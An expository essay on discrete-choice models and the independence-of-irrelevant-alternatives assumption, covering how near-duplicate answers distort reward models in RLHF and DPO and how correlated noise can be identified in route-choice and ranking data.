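*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a version of the two-bus problem with three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". A logit model with equal rewards predicts that adding "feline" will take choices from "dog", although "feline" means the same as "cat". Such duplicates are easy to produce in text because almost any answer has many equivalent phrasings.

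Their alternative is a population with two types of people and two kinds of message. Each person picks at random among the messages of the kind they like and ignores the rest. If there are equal numbers of dog lovers and cat lovers, people therefore still choose "dog" half the time after "feline" is added to the options.

This model shows when a logit reverses a majority preference. Suppose a share p of people prefer informative answers, the rest prefer concise ones, and the menu has three informative answers and one concise answer. Each informative answer gets p/3 of the choices and the concise one gets 1 − p. The logit gives the concise answer a higher reward if

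1 − p > p/3

which holds whenever p is below 3/4. With p = 0.7, each informative answer gets 23% and the concise one gets 30%, so the logit puts the concise answer ahead by log(0.30/0.233), or 0.25. From pairs with one answer of each kind, it would put the informative answer ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

The choice probabilities are the same as for the driver with three side streets, with λ near 0 and Δ = 0.85. The false bonus for the isolated option is log 3, or 1.10, which again exceeds Δ by 0.25. The reversal therefore depends on people being nearly indifferent between answers of the same kind. If they had their own reasons to prefer one informative answer to another, so that λ was 0.5, the logit would reverse only majorities below 63% in pairwise choices.

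### One GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4

Xu and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and answers from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short denial, while GPT-4 added some information about Oppenheimer. The researchers sampled 100 answers from each model for training and validation and another 100 from each for testing. They built two training sets of 800 queries. In one set, each query had one answer from each model. In the other, each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

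GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. On 30% of queries, the researchers told it to look for a concise answer, so it usually chose GPT-3.5's. On the other 70%, they told it to imagine learning about the question, so it usually chose GPT-4's. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether GPT-3.5's answer appeared with one GPT-4 answer or three. A logit model fitted to the pairs would have predicted 87.5% when there were three.

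The researchers then used the standard method to fit a reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, to each training set. They tested each model on 1,000 pairs and averaged the results over three runs. The model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher and agreed with the annotators on about 70% of test pairs, roughly the accuracy of always predicting the majority preference. The model trained on menus of four tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher, and its accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

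The experiment confirms that a neural reward model makes the mistake that the arithmetic predicts, but it is weak evidence about people. It used a single prompt, although Xu and colleagues say that others gave similar results, and the instructions to the simulated annotators more or less created the two types. The 70% majority was also just below the 75% threshold. With an 80% majority, the logit would have ranked the two kinds of answer correctly, though with a gap of 0.29 instead of 1.39.

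Xu and colleagues make a mistake when they explain the result. They write that if an annotator picks the concise answer with probability 2/5 against one informative answer, IIA implies a probability of 2/3 against three informative answers. The probability should fall to 2/11, since under IIA extra rivals can only reduce an option's share. This mistake doesn't affect the experiment. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are now outdated, so the scores have little bearing on current chatbots, but the reversal depends on the menu and on how annotators disagree, not on which models wrote the answers.

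### When a better model makes the data worse

In practice the mix of answers varies from query to query. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the starting language model writes each of the K answers on a menu independently and produces the majority's preferred kind with probability ζ. They prove that, with K of at least 3 and enough data, training leads to a model that writes almost nothing but the minority's kind if

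p < F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

F(ζ) is the average share of the majority's kind on menus that contain both kinds. A logit with equal rewards predicts that people choose each kind in proportion to its share of the menu. If people choose the majority's kind from these menus at a rate below F(ζ), the logit must give it the lower reward.

With pairs, F is always 1/2, so the learned reward favors what the majority prefers. With larger menus, F rises as the starting model gets better at writing what most people want. Suppose 70% of people prefer informative answers and each menu has four answers. The reward favors informative answers until the starting model writes them about 88% of the time, and then it favors uninformative ones. A developer who collected new choices after each round of training could therefore undo earlier progress.

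In their simulation, Xu and colleagues set p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.8. Models trained on pairs learned to write the majority's kind of answer, while those trained on larger menus learned to write the minority's. With three answers, F is also 0.6, so the theorem does not apply and the logit gives both kinds the same reward. With four answers, F is 0.66 and the minority's kind gets a reward 0.30 higher.

The extreme outcome in the theorem arises because Xu and colleagues let the penalty for drifting from the starting model become negligible as the data grow. But a fixed penalty would not prevent the harm. If a model is trained to maximise its average reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.30 in the wrong direction, the share of the majority's kind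 would fall from 80% to 17%. With the gap inferred from pairs, 0.41 in the right direction, it would rise above 99%.

Xu and colleagues prove the same result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model. DPO fits the model π directly to the choices, using β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of an answer y, where π₀ is the starting model. Its optimum is the same policy as the two-step method's, so it has the same fault.

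### Methods that fail even with pairs

Two other methods go wrong without any duplicates on the menu. Inclusive learning aims to produce a model that reflects the range of people's preferences, so it should write the two kinds of message 60% and 40% of the time if that is how people divide. It uses the log-probability of a message as its reward. To fit a 60–40 split in pairs, a message of the first kind must be 1.5 times as probable as one of the second. But the total probability of a kind also depends on how many messages it includes. If there are 10 messages of the first kind and n of the second, and the penalty is negligible, the model writes the first kind with probability

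15 / (15 + n)

This is 60% when n = 10, as intended, but 13% when n = 100 and 1.5% when n = 1,000. Xu and colleagues prove that it goes to zero as n grows. They prove the same for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which trains the model until each chosen message is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. DPO avoids this problem because it compares each message's probability with its probability under the starting model, which is already low when there are many ways to phrase the same idea.

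Xu and colleagues infer that inclusive learning and SLiC will favour long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more equivalent phrasings than one that takes ten, so the model would tend to express the longer idea even if most people preferred the shorter one. They did not test this prediction on a real language model. Their proof also assumes that the model gives every message of the same kind the same probability, whereas a real model might put most of the probability on a few phrasings.

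### Why ordinary pairwise training mostly escapes

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common procedure, which fits a reward model to pairs of answers and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. In their two-type population, comparing answers in pairs avoids the flaw however many duplicates there are. Choices between answers of different kinds give p directly, and two answers of the same kind are equally likely to be chosen, which the logit fits with equal rewards.

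For larger menus, they suggest converting each choice into several pairwise choices, which they think might be more robust. Whether this helps depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Suppose annotators only pick the best of four answers, three of them informative and one concise, and the analyst records a win for the chosen answer over each of the others. An annotator who prefers informative answers contributes one win over the concise answer, while one who prefers concise answers contributes three wins over informative ones. The ratio of informative to concise wins is p to 3(1 − p), so the reward still reverses when p is below 3/4.

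If annotators rank all four answers, each person contributes three wins for the kind they prefer over the other, whichever kind that is, so splitting the rankings into pairs gives the right result. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and converted them into all the possible pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings is more efficient, but their proof assumes that the model is true. It isn't true of the two-type population, and fitting it to whole rankings now overrates the answers that have duplicates. The table gives the results for three informative answers and one concise answer, with p = 0.7 in the middle column.

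| Data and method | Inferred advantage of informative answers | Informative answers come out ahead if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one answer of each kind | 0.85 | 50% |
| Best of four, logit | −0.25 | 75% |
| Best of four, split into pairs | −0.25 | 75% |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | 1.37 | 41% |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 0.85 | 50% |

### Duplicates in a set of pairs

Comparing answers in pairs no longer prevents the fault when people disagree in more complicated ways. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a near-duplicate of one answer can substantially change a reward fitted to pairs, even with unlimited data. This happens because the standard fit ranks answers by their average win rate if every pair appears equally often, which is the link with the Borda count described earlier. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*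 (2025) reaches the same conclusion for DPO.

Suppose annotators compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Of these annotators, 60% rank romance first, 40% rank it last, and 75% prefer art to food. Romance wins 60% of its comparisons and art wins 57.5%. If a second food description is added, almost identical to the first, romance still wins 60%, but art wins 63% because more of its comparisons are now against food. The reward model then ranks art first, though nobody's opinion has changed and most people prefer romance to art. If a single Bradley–Terry model described everyone, the extra description would do essentially no harm.

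Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced their red, blue and green example in a simulation. A policy trained on comparisons of red and blue nearly always chose blue, but adding green switched it to red. The voting rule they propose instead, a maximal lottery, chose blue in both cases.

Procaccia and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model but change how much each comparison counts. They represent each answer as a point in space and weight it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Near-duplicates split roughly the weight one answer would have alone, so adding a copy barely changes the fitted reward. Like LESS, the method discounts crowded options using the analyst's measure of similarity, which may differ from the annotators'. But it changes how the reward is fitted, while LESS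 changes the choice probabilities.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini wrote and then judged in the role of three types of annotator. The standard fit ranked romance highest on the original data and art highest when the data included near-duplicates, while the weighted fit gave about the same rewards both times. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, and they caution that it doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice. Real answers might not fall into such distinct categories. Each answer in the test also appeared in only one comparison, although the theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair.

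### Newer choice models

Tang and Feng developed training methods for choices of the best answer, or of the best few in order, from a longer list. One uses the logit. Another uses a model called Mallows-RMJ, which assumes a true ranking of the answers and makes the probability of choosing an answer proportional to φᵈ, where φ is between 0 and 1 and d is the number of answers on the menu that rank above it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark:

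| Training method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Logit, best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% |

The raw win rates favour the new methods, but most of the advantage disappears after the adjustment for length. Larger menus did not reverse the reward here. Based on the two-type model, this may be because a single reward model rather than a group of people made all the choices, so no minority could concentrate its votes on an isolated answer. Tang and Feng mention nested logit and probit as possible alternatives but did not train with either.

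*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixed logit to pairs of answers. Because some preferences are stronger than others, it lets β in the DPO formula vary at random and learns the distribution of β together with the language model. The paper reports better overall results than DPO on three sets of preference data, including two designed to capture differences in values. The gains were largest where the learned distribution was most spread out. But β is always positive, so varying it can change how strongly people prefer one answer to another but can't reverse the preference.

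Neither of these models would have prevented the reversal in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the concise answer got 30% of the choices and each informative answer got about 23%. If β varies but the rewards are the same for everyone, the most popular answer on the menu must have the highest reward. Mallows-RMJ doesn't satisfy IIA, but its most likely ranking is the one that puts the fewest answers, on average, above the chosen answer. That average is 2p if the concise answer ranks first and 3 − 2p if it ranks last, so the concise answer ranks first whenever p is below 3/4, the same threshold as in the logit.

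Neither model can represent that three of the four answers are alike. A nested logit with a nest for each style could correct the reward, but someone would have to sort the answers into styles first. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) instead tries to learn the correlations by fitting a probit to people's favourites from sets of three answers.

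## What data can tell correlated noise from preference?

A logit with a free reward for each option fits any shares on a single menu exactly if each reward is the logarithm of that option's share. For the driver who takes the motorway on half her trips and each of three side streets on a sixth, estimating the three reward gaps uses all the information in the shares. To estimate a correlation as well, the analyst needs menus that vary or a reward with fewer free parameters.

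### Changing the menu or the features

Suppose the city closes two of the three side streets. In a nested logit with equally good side streets, the log odds of taking a side street then fall by λ log 3, so the analyst can estimate λ from the change in the motorway's share. For example, a rise from 50% to 63% means that λ is about 0.5. With 100 trips before the closure and 100 after it, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.26, which is too large to exclude 0 or 1 with much confidence. With 1,000 trips in each period, the standard error falls to 0.08. The estimate also assumes that the closure changes only which routes are available. If diverted traffic jams the remaining side street, more drivers will choose the motorway and the analyst will underestimate the correlation.

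Features that change from day to day can also help tell correlated noise from preference. Suppose roadworks on some mornings lower the reward of one side street, B1, by 1. With λ = 0.5, about 69% of the trips that leave B1 go to the other two side streets, compared with 40% if the errors are independent. Without roadworks, motorway trips are three times as common as trips on B2. With roadworks, that ratio stays at 3 if the errors are independent but falls to 2.5 if λ = 0.5.

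This works only because the analyst assumes that a delay on B1 does not affect B2's reward. If B2's reward could depend on B1's delay, a logit with independent errors would fit the roadworks data too. Aboutaleb and colleagues conclude that IIA holds or fails for a particular specification of the reward, not for the choice situation itself.

### Why pairs are not enough

Suppose now that each option has a fixed reward and the analyst can choose which menus to offer. *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, a 2025 paper by four MIT researchers, asks which menus reveal the covariance matrix Ω of the errors. In a probit, a choice between two options has probability

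P(i over j) = Φ( (rᵢ − rⱼ) / σᵢⱼ )

σᵢⱼ² = Ωᵢᵢ + Ωⱼⱼ − 2Ωᵢⱼ

Choices between two options reveal only the ratio of the reward gap to the spread of the difference in errors. If one option wins 69% of the time, the gap may be 0.5 with a spread of 1, or 1 with a spread of 2.

Comparing every pair doesn't solve the problem. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, but there are n − 2 more unknowns than that, counting the reward gaps and the free entries of the covariance matrix. Four routes, for example, give six win rates for eight unknowns. The MIT researchers prove that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of rewards and covariances produce exactly the same pairwise choices. The clearest case is when all the rewards are equal, because every pair then splits 50/50 whatever the covariances are.

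An analyst can get around this result when a feature varies and has the same weight in every comparison. Suppose tolls change daily and a dollar always lowers the reward by the same amount. If the side streets' errors have correlation 0.75 and the motorway's error is independent, with equal variances, the difference in errors between two side streets has half the spread of the difference between the motorway and a side street. A dollar of toll therefore has twice the effect, on the probit scale, on the choice between two side streets as on the choice between the motorway and a side street, and the analyst can calculate the correlation from that ratio. Chatbot answers have no obvious equivalent of a toll, so the theorem matters more for them than for roads.

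### What a third option adds

Take the motorway and two side streets with equal rewards and normal errors of equal variance. The errors of the side streets have correlation ρ and the motorway's is independent. With all three open, the driver takes the motorway with probability

P(A) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π

This is 33% when ρ = 0, 42% when ρ = 0.75, and approaches 50% as ρ approaches 1. The pairwise choices show that the rewards are equal, and the three-way choice then gives the correlation. Neither is enough alone, because a logit also fits the choices from a single menu of three perfectly.

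The general proof uses the probabilities of all six rankings of three options. An analyst who has both pairwise and best-of-three choices can calculate them. For example, the probability of the ranking i, j, k is the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of the three.

1. Subtract the average of the three utilities, which never affects a choice. The remaining utilities lie in a plane. Three lines through the origin, one for each possible tie, cut the plane into six wedges, and each wedge corresponds to one ranking.
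2. Stretch the plane until the normal distribution is round, with a spread of 1 in every direction. The covariances now appear as the angles between the lines, and the rewards as the position of the distribution's centre.
3. Read off how far the centre lies from each line. If one option beats another with probability p, the signed distance is Φ⁻¹(p).
4. Find the angles. With the distances fixed, the probability of the region where two chosen comparisons both go a given way rises steadily with its angle, so only one angle fits.
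5. Undo the stretching to recover the rewards and covariances, up to a common scale.

With more than three options, the rewards and covariances estimated from each set of three are in that set's own units. If two sets share a pair of options, the difference between those options must have the same spread in both sets, which fixes one set's units relative to the other's. Linking the sets this way puts every reward and covariance on the same scale.

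The resulting correlations still depend on a convention, because adding the same error to every option doesn't change which one is chosen. The MIT researchers make the utilities sum to zero, so independent errors of equal variance on ten options appear as correlations of −0.11. A slightly negative estimate is therefore not evidence that people who like one option dislike the other.

### How many choices it takes

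The paper also proves a bound on the data needed. Let γ be the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. An algorithm that can choose which triples to ask about estimates every reward and covariance to within ε, with high probability, if the number of rankings it receives is at least of the order of

n² / (ε² γ²⁴)

ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in n and ε. Each pair of options has to appear together about 1/ε² times, because otherwise two different covariance matrices would be too hard to tell apart.

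The upper bound is proportional to γ⁻²⁴, so halving γ multiplies it by about 17 million. Three options have six rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and γ⁻²⁴ is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The lower bound has no such factor, and ordinary estimates can be far better than the upper bound guarantees. In the example with the motorway and two side streets, an analyst who already knows that the rewards are equal and the motorway's error is independent can estimate a correlation of 0.75 from 1,000 three-way choices, with a standard error of about 0.09.

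When two options are near-copies, rankings that place another option between them become rare. At ρ = 0.75, the driver ranks the motorway between the two side streets 16% of the time, or 8% for each order of the side streets. At ρ = 0.99, each order has a probability of 1.6%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the options whose correlation most distorts the rewards estimated with a logit model.

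The factor n² is also a problem when nearly every option is new, as with chatbot answers, because most pairs never appear together. An analyst then has to predict covariances from features of the options.

### Simulated people, sushi and films

To test their method, the researchers drew six options for each person, revealed how that person ranked four of them, and predicted which of the other two the person preferred. The models describe the whole population, so the information about the individual comes from the four ranked options. A logit cannot use that information because, under independent errors, a person's ranking of some options does not help predict their ranking of the rest.

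The first tests used simulated people whose utilities followed a probit. The table gives the median accuracy.

| Rewards | Errors | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Independent, same variance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal | Covariances of ±1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | Random covariances | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Random | Independent, same variance | 70% | 66% | 70% |
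| Random | Covariances of ±1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Random | Random covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |

When rewards are equal, a probit trained on pairs does no better than chance, as the theorem implies. The probit fitted to pairs also estimated nonzero correlations in data that had none, and its estimates depended on the starting point of the search.

The 79% comes from an extreme case. Taken literally, covariances of ±1 with variances of 1 split the options into two groups, and a person who likes one group dislikes the other. Two options in the same group tie when their rewards are equal, so nobody can predict those comparisons, and 79% is probably close to the best possible score. When their rewards differ, the better option always wins. A 100% win rate then strongly suggests that the two options have the same errors, which may be why pairs were enough to reach 95%. This is consistent with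 the theorem, since a model can predict choices well without having the right covariance matrix.

The advantage nearly disappeared on real preferences. The researchers used rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, in 16 combinations of data and features. To the nearest percentage point, the best-of-three probit had the same median accuracy as the logit in 14 of them. It was one point less accurate on one version of the MovieLens film ratings and two points more accurate (68% against 66%) on the sushi data in which everybody ranked every item. The researchers attribute the modest gains to large differences in average popularity, which a logit captures.

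The probit trained on pairs did worse than the logit in all 16 cases. An analyst who has only pairwise data may therefore lose accuracy by adding correlations. In six of the cases, the models used a language model's numerical summary of each film, and the best-of-three probit only equalled the logit. Of the 16 cases, these six most resemble chatbot answers, where a model has to infer correlations from content.

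Some of the estimated correlations were still plausible. Viewers who liked the first *Spider-Man* film more than average tended to like its sequel too, with a correlation of 0.56, and the correlation between the two volumes of *Kill Bill* was 0.57.

Correlation mattered more when the researchers used the models to design a menu. They looked for the two kinds of sushi that would give people the highest expected utility if each person took their favourite of the two. Under the logit, the best pair was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular. Under the best-of-three probit, one of the tunas was replaced by sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to many people who care less for tuna. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can thus lead to different menus. More people in the test group found their top choices on the menu with sea urchin, although this does not measure utility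 directly.

### One person's noise or a difference between people

The sushi results concern correlation across a population. People who rank one of the two tuna items unusually high tend to rank the other high too, but this doesn't imply that any one person's liking for tuna varies from meal to meal. Differences between people and variation within one person call for different rewards, even when the pooled choices are identical.

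Suppose two cities each have a motorway and three near-identical side streets. In the first, half the drivers always prefer the motorway and the other half always prefer the side streets. In the second, every driver is equally likely each morning to prefer the motorway or the side streets, regardless of earlier mornings. Half of all trips use the motorway in both cities, and this share stays the same if two side streets close. An analyst who sees only one trip per driver therefore can't distinguish the cities by changing which routes are open. A second trip by the same driver can distinguish them, because a driver in the first city makes the same choice between motorway and side streets both times, while a driver in the second does so half the time.

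To separate the two sources in general, write driver i's taste for a bridge on day t as

bᵢₜ = b̄ + uᵢ + vᵢₜ

where uᵢ is her lasting departure from the average and vᵢₜ is a daily variation, independent across days. On a single day, the errors of two bridge routes have covariance Var(u) + Var(v). The error of one bridge route today and that of another tomorrow have covariance Var(u) only. The difference between the two is the correlation within one person's choices. If her moods last for several days, v also contributes to the covariance between nearby days, so the analyst needs trips far enough apart for the moods to have passed.

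If a reward is meant to describe one person, u belongs in the reward, not the noise. In the first city, a reward fitted to everyone's trips would describe drivers as indifferent, though none of them are. A route planner there should infer which kind of driver it is serving. In the second city, the same average reward describes each driver correctly, and last week's trips don't help predict tomorrow's.

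Studies that observe each person only once can't distinguish correlated noise from preference. In Bobu and colleagues' study of route choices, each person made one choice, so the λ of about 0.24 calculated from it could reflect stable differences in how people like to walk around obstacles. The sushi test has a similar limit because the four known items and the two to be predicted come from the same ranking. A passing mood would improve the predictions just as a lasting taste would.

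### Testing for independence

Economists often want to know whether a logit is adequate before they build anything more complicated. Looking at the logit's own predictions is no use, since, as Stata's manual points out, a fitted logit satisfies IIA whether or not people do. Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed a test in 1984 that compares two sets of estimates:

1. Fit a logit to all the choices, which gives weights θ̂ and their covariance matrix V.
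2. Pick a subset of the options. Discard every trip on which the driver chose something else, treat the subset as the whole menu for the remaining trips, and fit the logit again, which gives θ̂ₛ and Vₛ.
3. Compute H = (θ̂ₛ − θ̂)ᵀ (Vₛ − V)⁻¹ (θ̂ₛ − θ̂).

If the logit is correct, leaving out options makes the estimates less precise but does not shift them systematically. H then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each weight compared, and a large value is evidence against IIA.

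The earlier driver puts a weight of 0.1 on a minute of travel, but a logit fitted to the side streets alone gives 0.2. If travel times vary on every route, a fit that includes the motorway gives a weight between the two. Dropping the motorway therefore changes the weight, and with enough trips the test will detect the change. But dropping one side street leaves a mixture of the same two kinds of choice, so the weight may hardly change.

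The test deletes the trips of drivers who took one road and refits the model to the rest, whereas a real closure would make those drivers choose again. If every driver faces the same menu and the model has only a constant for each option, deleting those trips leaves the ratios among the other options' shares unchanged. The two fits then agree exactly, however strongly the errors are correlated. The test can detect correlation only if the features vary, so it depends on the same restrictions on the reward as the roadworks example.

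The analyst also has to choose the subset, a weakness that Aboutaleb and colleagues emphasise. Four options allow ten subsets with at least two members, not counting the full menu, and ten options allow 1,012. Testing all 1,012 at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms on average even if the logit were correct. In small samples, Vₛ − V can also fail to be a valid covariance matrix, and H may be negative. A rejection may mean that the errors are correlated, but it may also mean that the reward lacks a feature or treats a curved effect as a straight line.

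A more direct approach is to fit a model that allows correlation and test whether the correlation is needed. Stata's manual suggests fitting a mixed logit and testing whether the variances of its random weights are zero. This doesn't require deleting options, but it can detect only the kinds of correlation that the analyst included in the model.

### Learning the groups

An analyst who finds correlated noise must still work out which options share it. In 2016, Austin Benson and colleagues proposed a method that tests, for each pair of options, whether adding a third changes how often people choose one of the pair over the other. If adding a second bus changes the odds of car against bus but not the odds of car against bicycle, the noise in the two buses is probably correlated. The algorithm uses the test results to group the options into a tree of nests, and the analyst then fits the reward.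 The number of tests must grow at least with the square of the number of options.

Aboutaleb and colleagues object to finding the tree before specifying the reward, because the right tree depends on which features the reward includes. Their algorithm fits both together. It has only finitely many trees to search, because a tree with n options has at most n − 2 nests below the root if each contains at least two branches. They also require the noise within a nest to shrink at each level down the tree, which keeps the model consistent with utility maximisation.

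The tree-search method has been applied to a survey on travel in Massachusetts, but a better search cannot supply information that the choices lack. If all the choices come from one fixed menu and the model has a free constant for each option, every tree fits the choice shares perfectly, so all trees have the same likelihood. When features vary, the chosen tree is only as reliable as the assumed form of the reward. For example, if the dislike of long journeys is curved but the model fits it as a straight line, the slow options can look like a nest with correlated noise.

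### What a record of turns can identify

The same obstacle arises at every state in sequential choices. Suppose a city has 100 junctions with three possible turns at each. A complete record of a driver's habits gives 200 free probabilities, two per junction. The analyst must find 300 rewards, one per turn. If the analyst fixes the reward of one turn at each junction, the remaining 200 fit the record exactly, which leaves no probabilities to check the assumed noise.

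Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much such records determine without assuming a particular formula for the reward. They built on a 1993 result by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, which converts choice probabilities into differences between the values of actions. The conversion depends on the distribution of the shocks. With independent Gumbel shocks, it is

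Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log[ π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ]

If the driver takes three turns with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the formula puts the first turn's value 0.69 above the others, even if all three have equal value and the other two are near-copies, like the two buses. The analyst can recover the rewards only after assuming a distribution for the shocks, a discount factor and the payoff of a reference action. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the rewards will be wrong, even though they reproduce every observed turn.

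Choosing the reference differently does not help tell correlated noise from preference. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the analyst can fix the average reward under some reference policy at each state, instead of fixing one action's reward. This picks out one of the rewards compatible with the behaviour under Gumbel shocks, but it provides no evidence that the shocks are Gumbel or independent.

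Observing the same driver in different environments adds real information. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 theorem by Haoyang Cao and colleagues, which shows that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant. The reason is that the reward is the same in both and cancels when the analyst subtracts one log-policy from the other:

log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = V₂(s) − V₁(s) + β( E₁[V₁(s′)] − E₂[V₂(s′)] )

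In the city with 100 junctions, this gives 300 equations for 200 unknown values of V. The analyst can compute the rewards from those values. At least 100 equations are left over, and they will generally conflict if the noise model is wrong. With two environments, the analyst could therefore test the assumption of independence as well as identify the reward. The theorem assumes logit choices, so it does not show that the extra equations are enough to estimate a correlation. The extra equations also help only if the driver's noise is the same in both environments, which may not be true if one of them is unfamiliar to her.

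Ordinary route data may already contain this kind of variation. When a driver's destination changes, the value she places on each junction changes, but her dislike of each road presumably stays the same. If the analyst lets the reward depend freely on the destination, as the neural network fitted to Shanghai taxi trips does, this information is lost, because trips to one destination can no longer show that the reward inferred for another is wrong.

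Data from several demonstrators can help in a similar way. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. This requires the experts to share one reward. If far-sighted drivers also dread the bridge more, an analyst who assumes a common reward will attribute some of that dread to how far ahead they plan.
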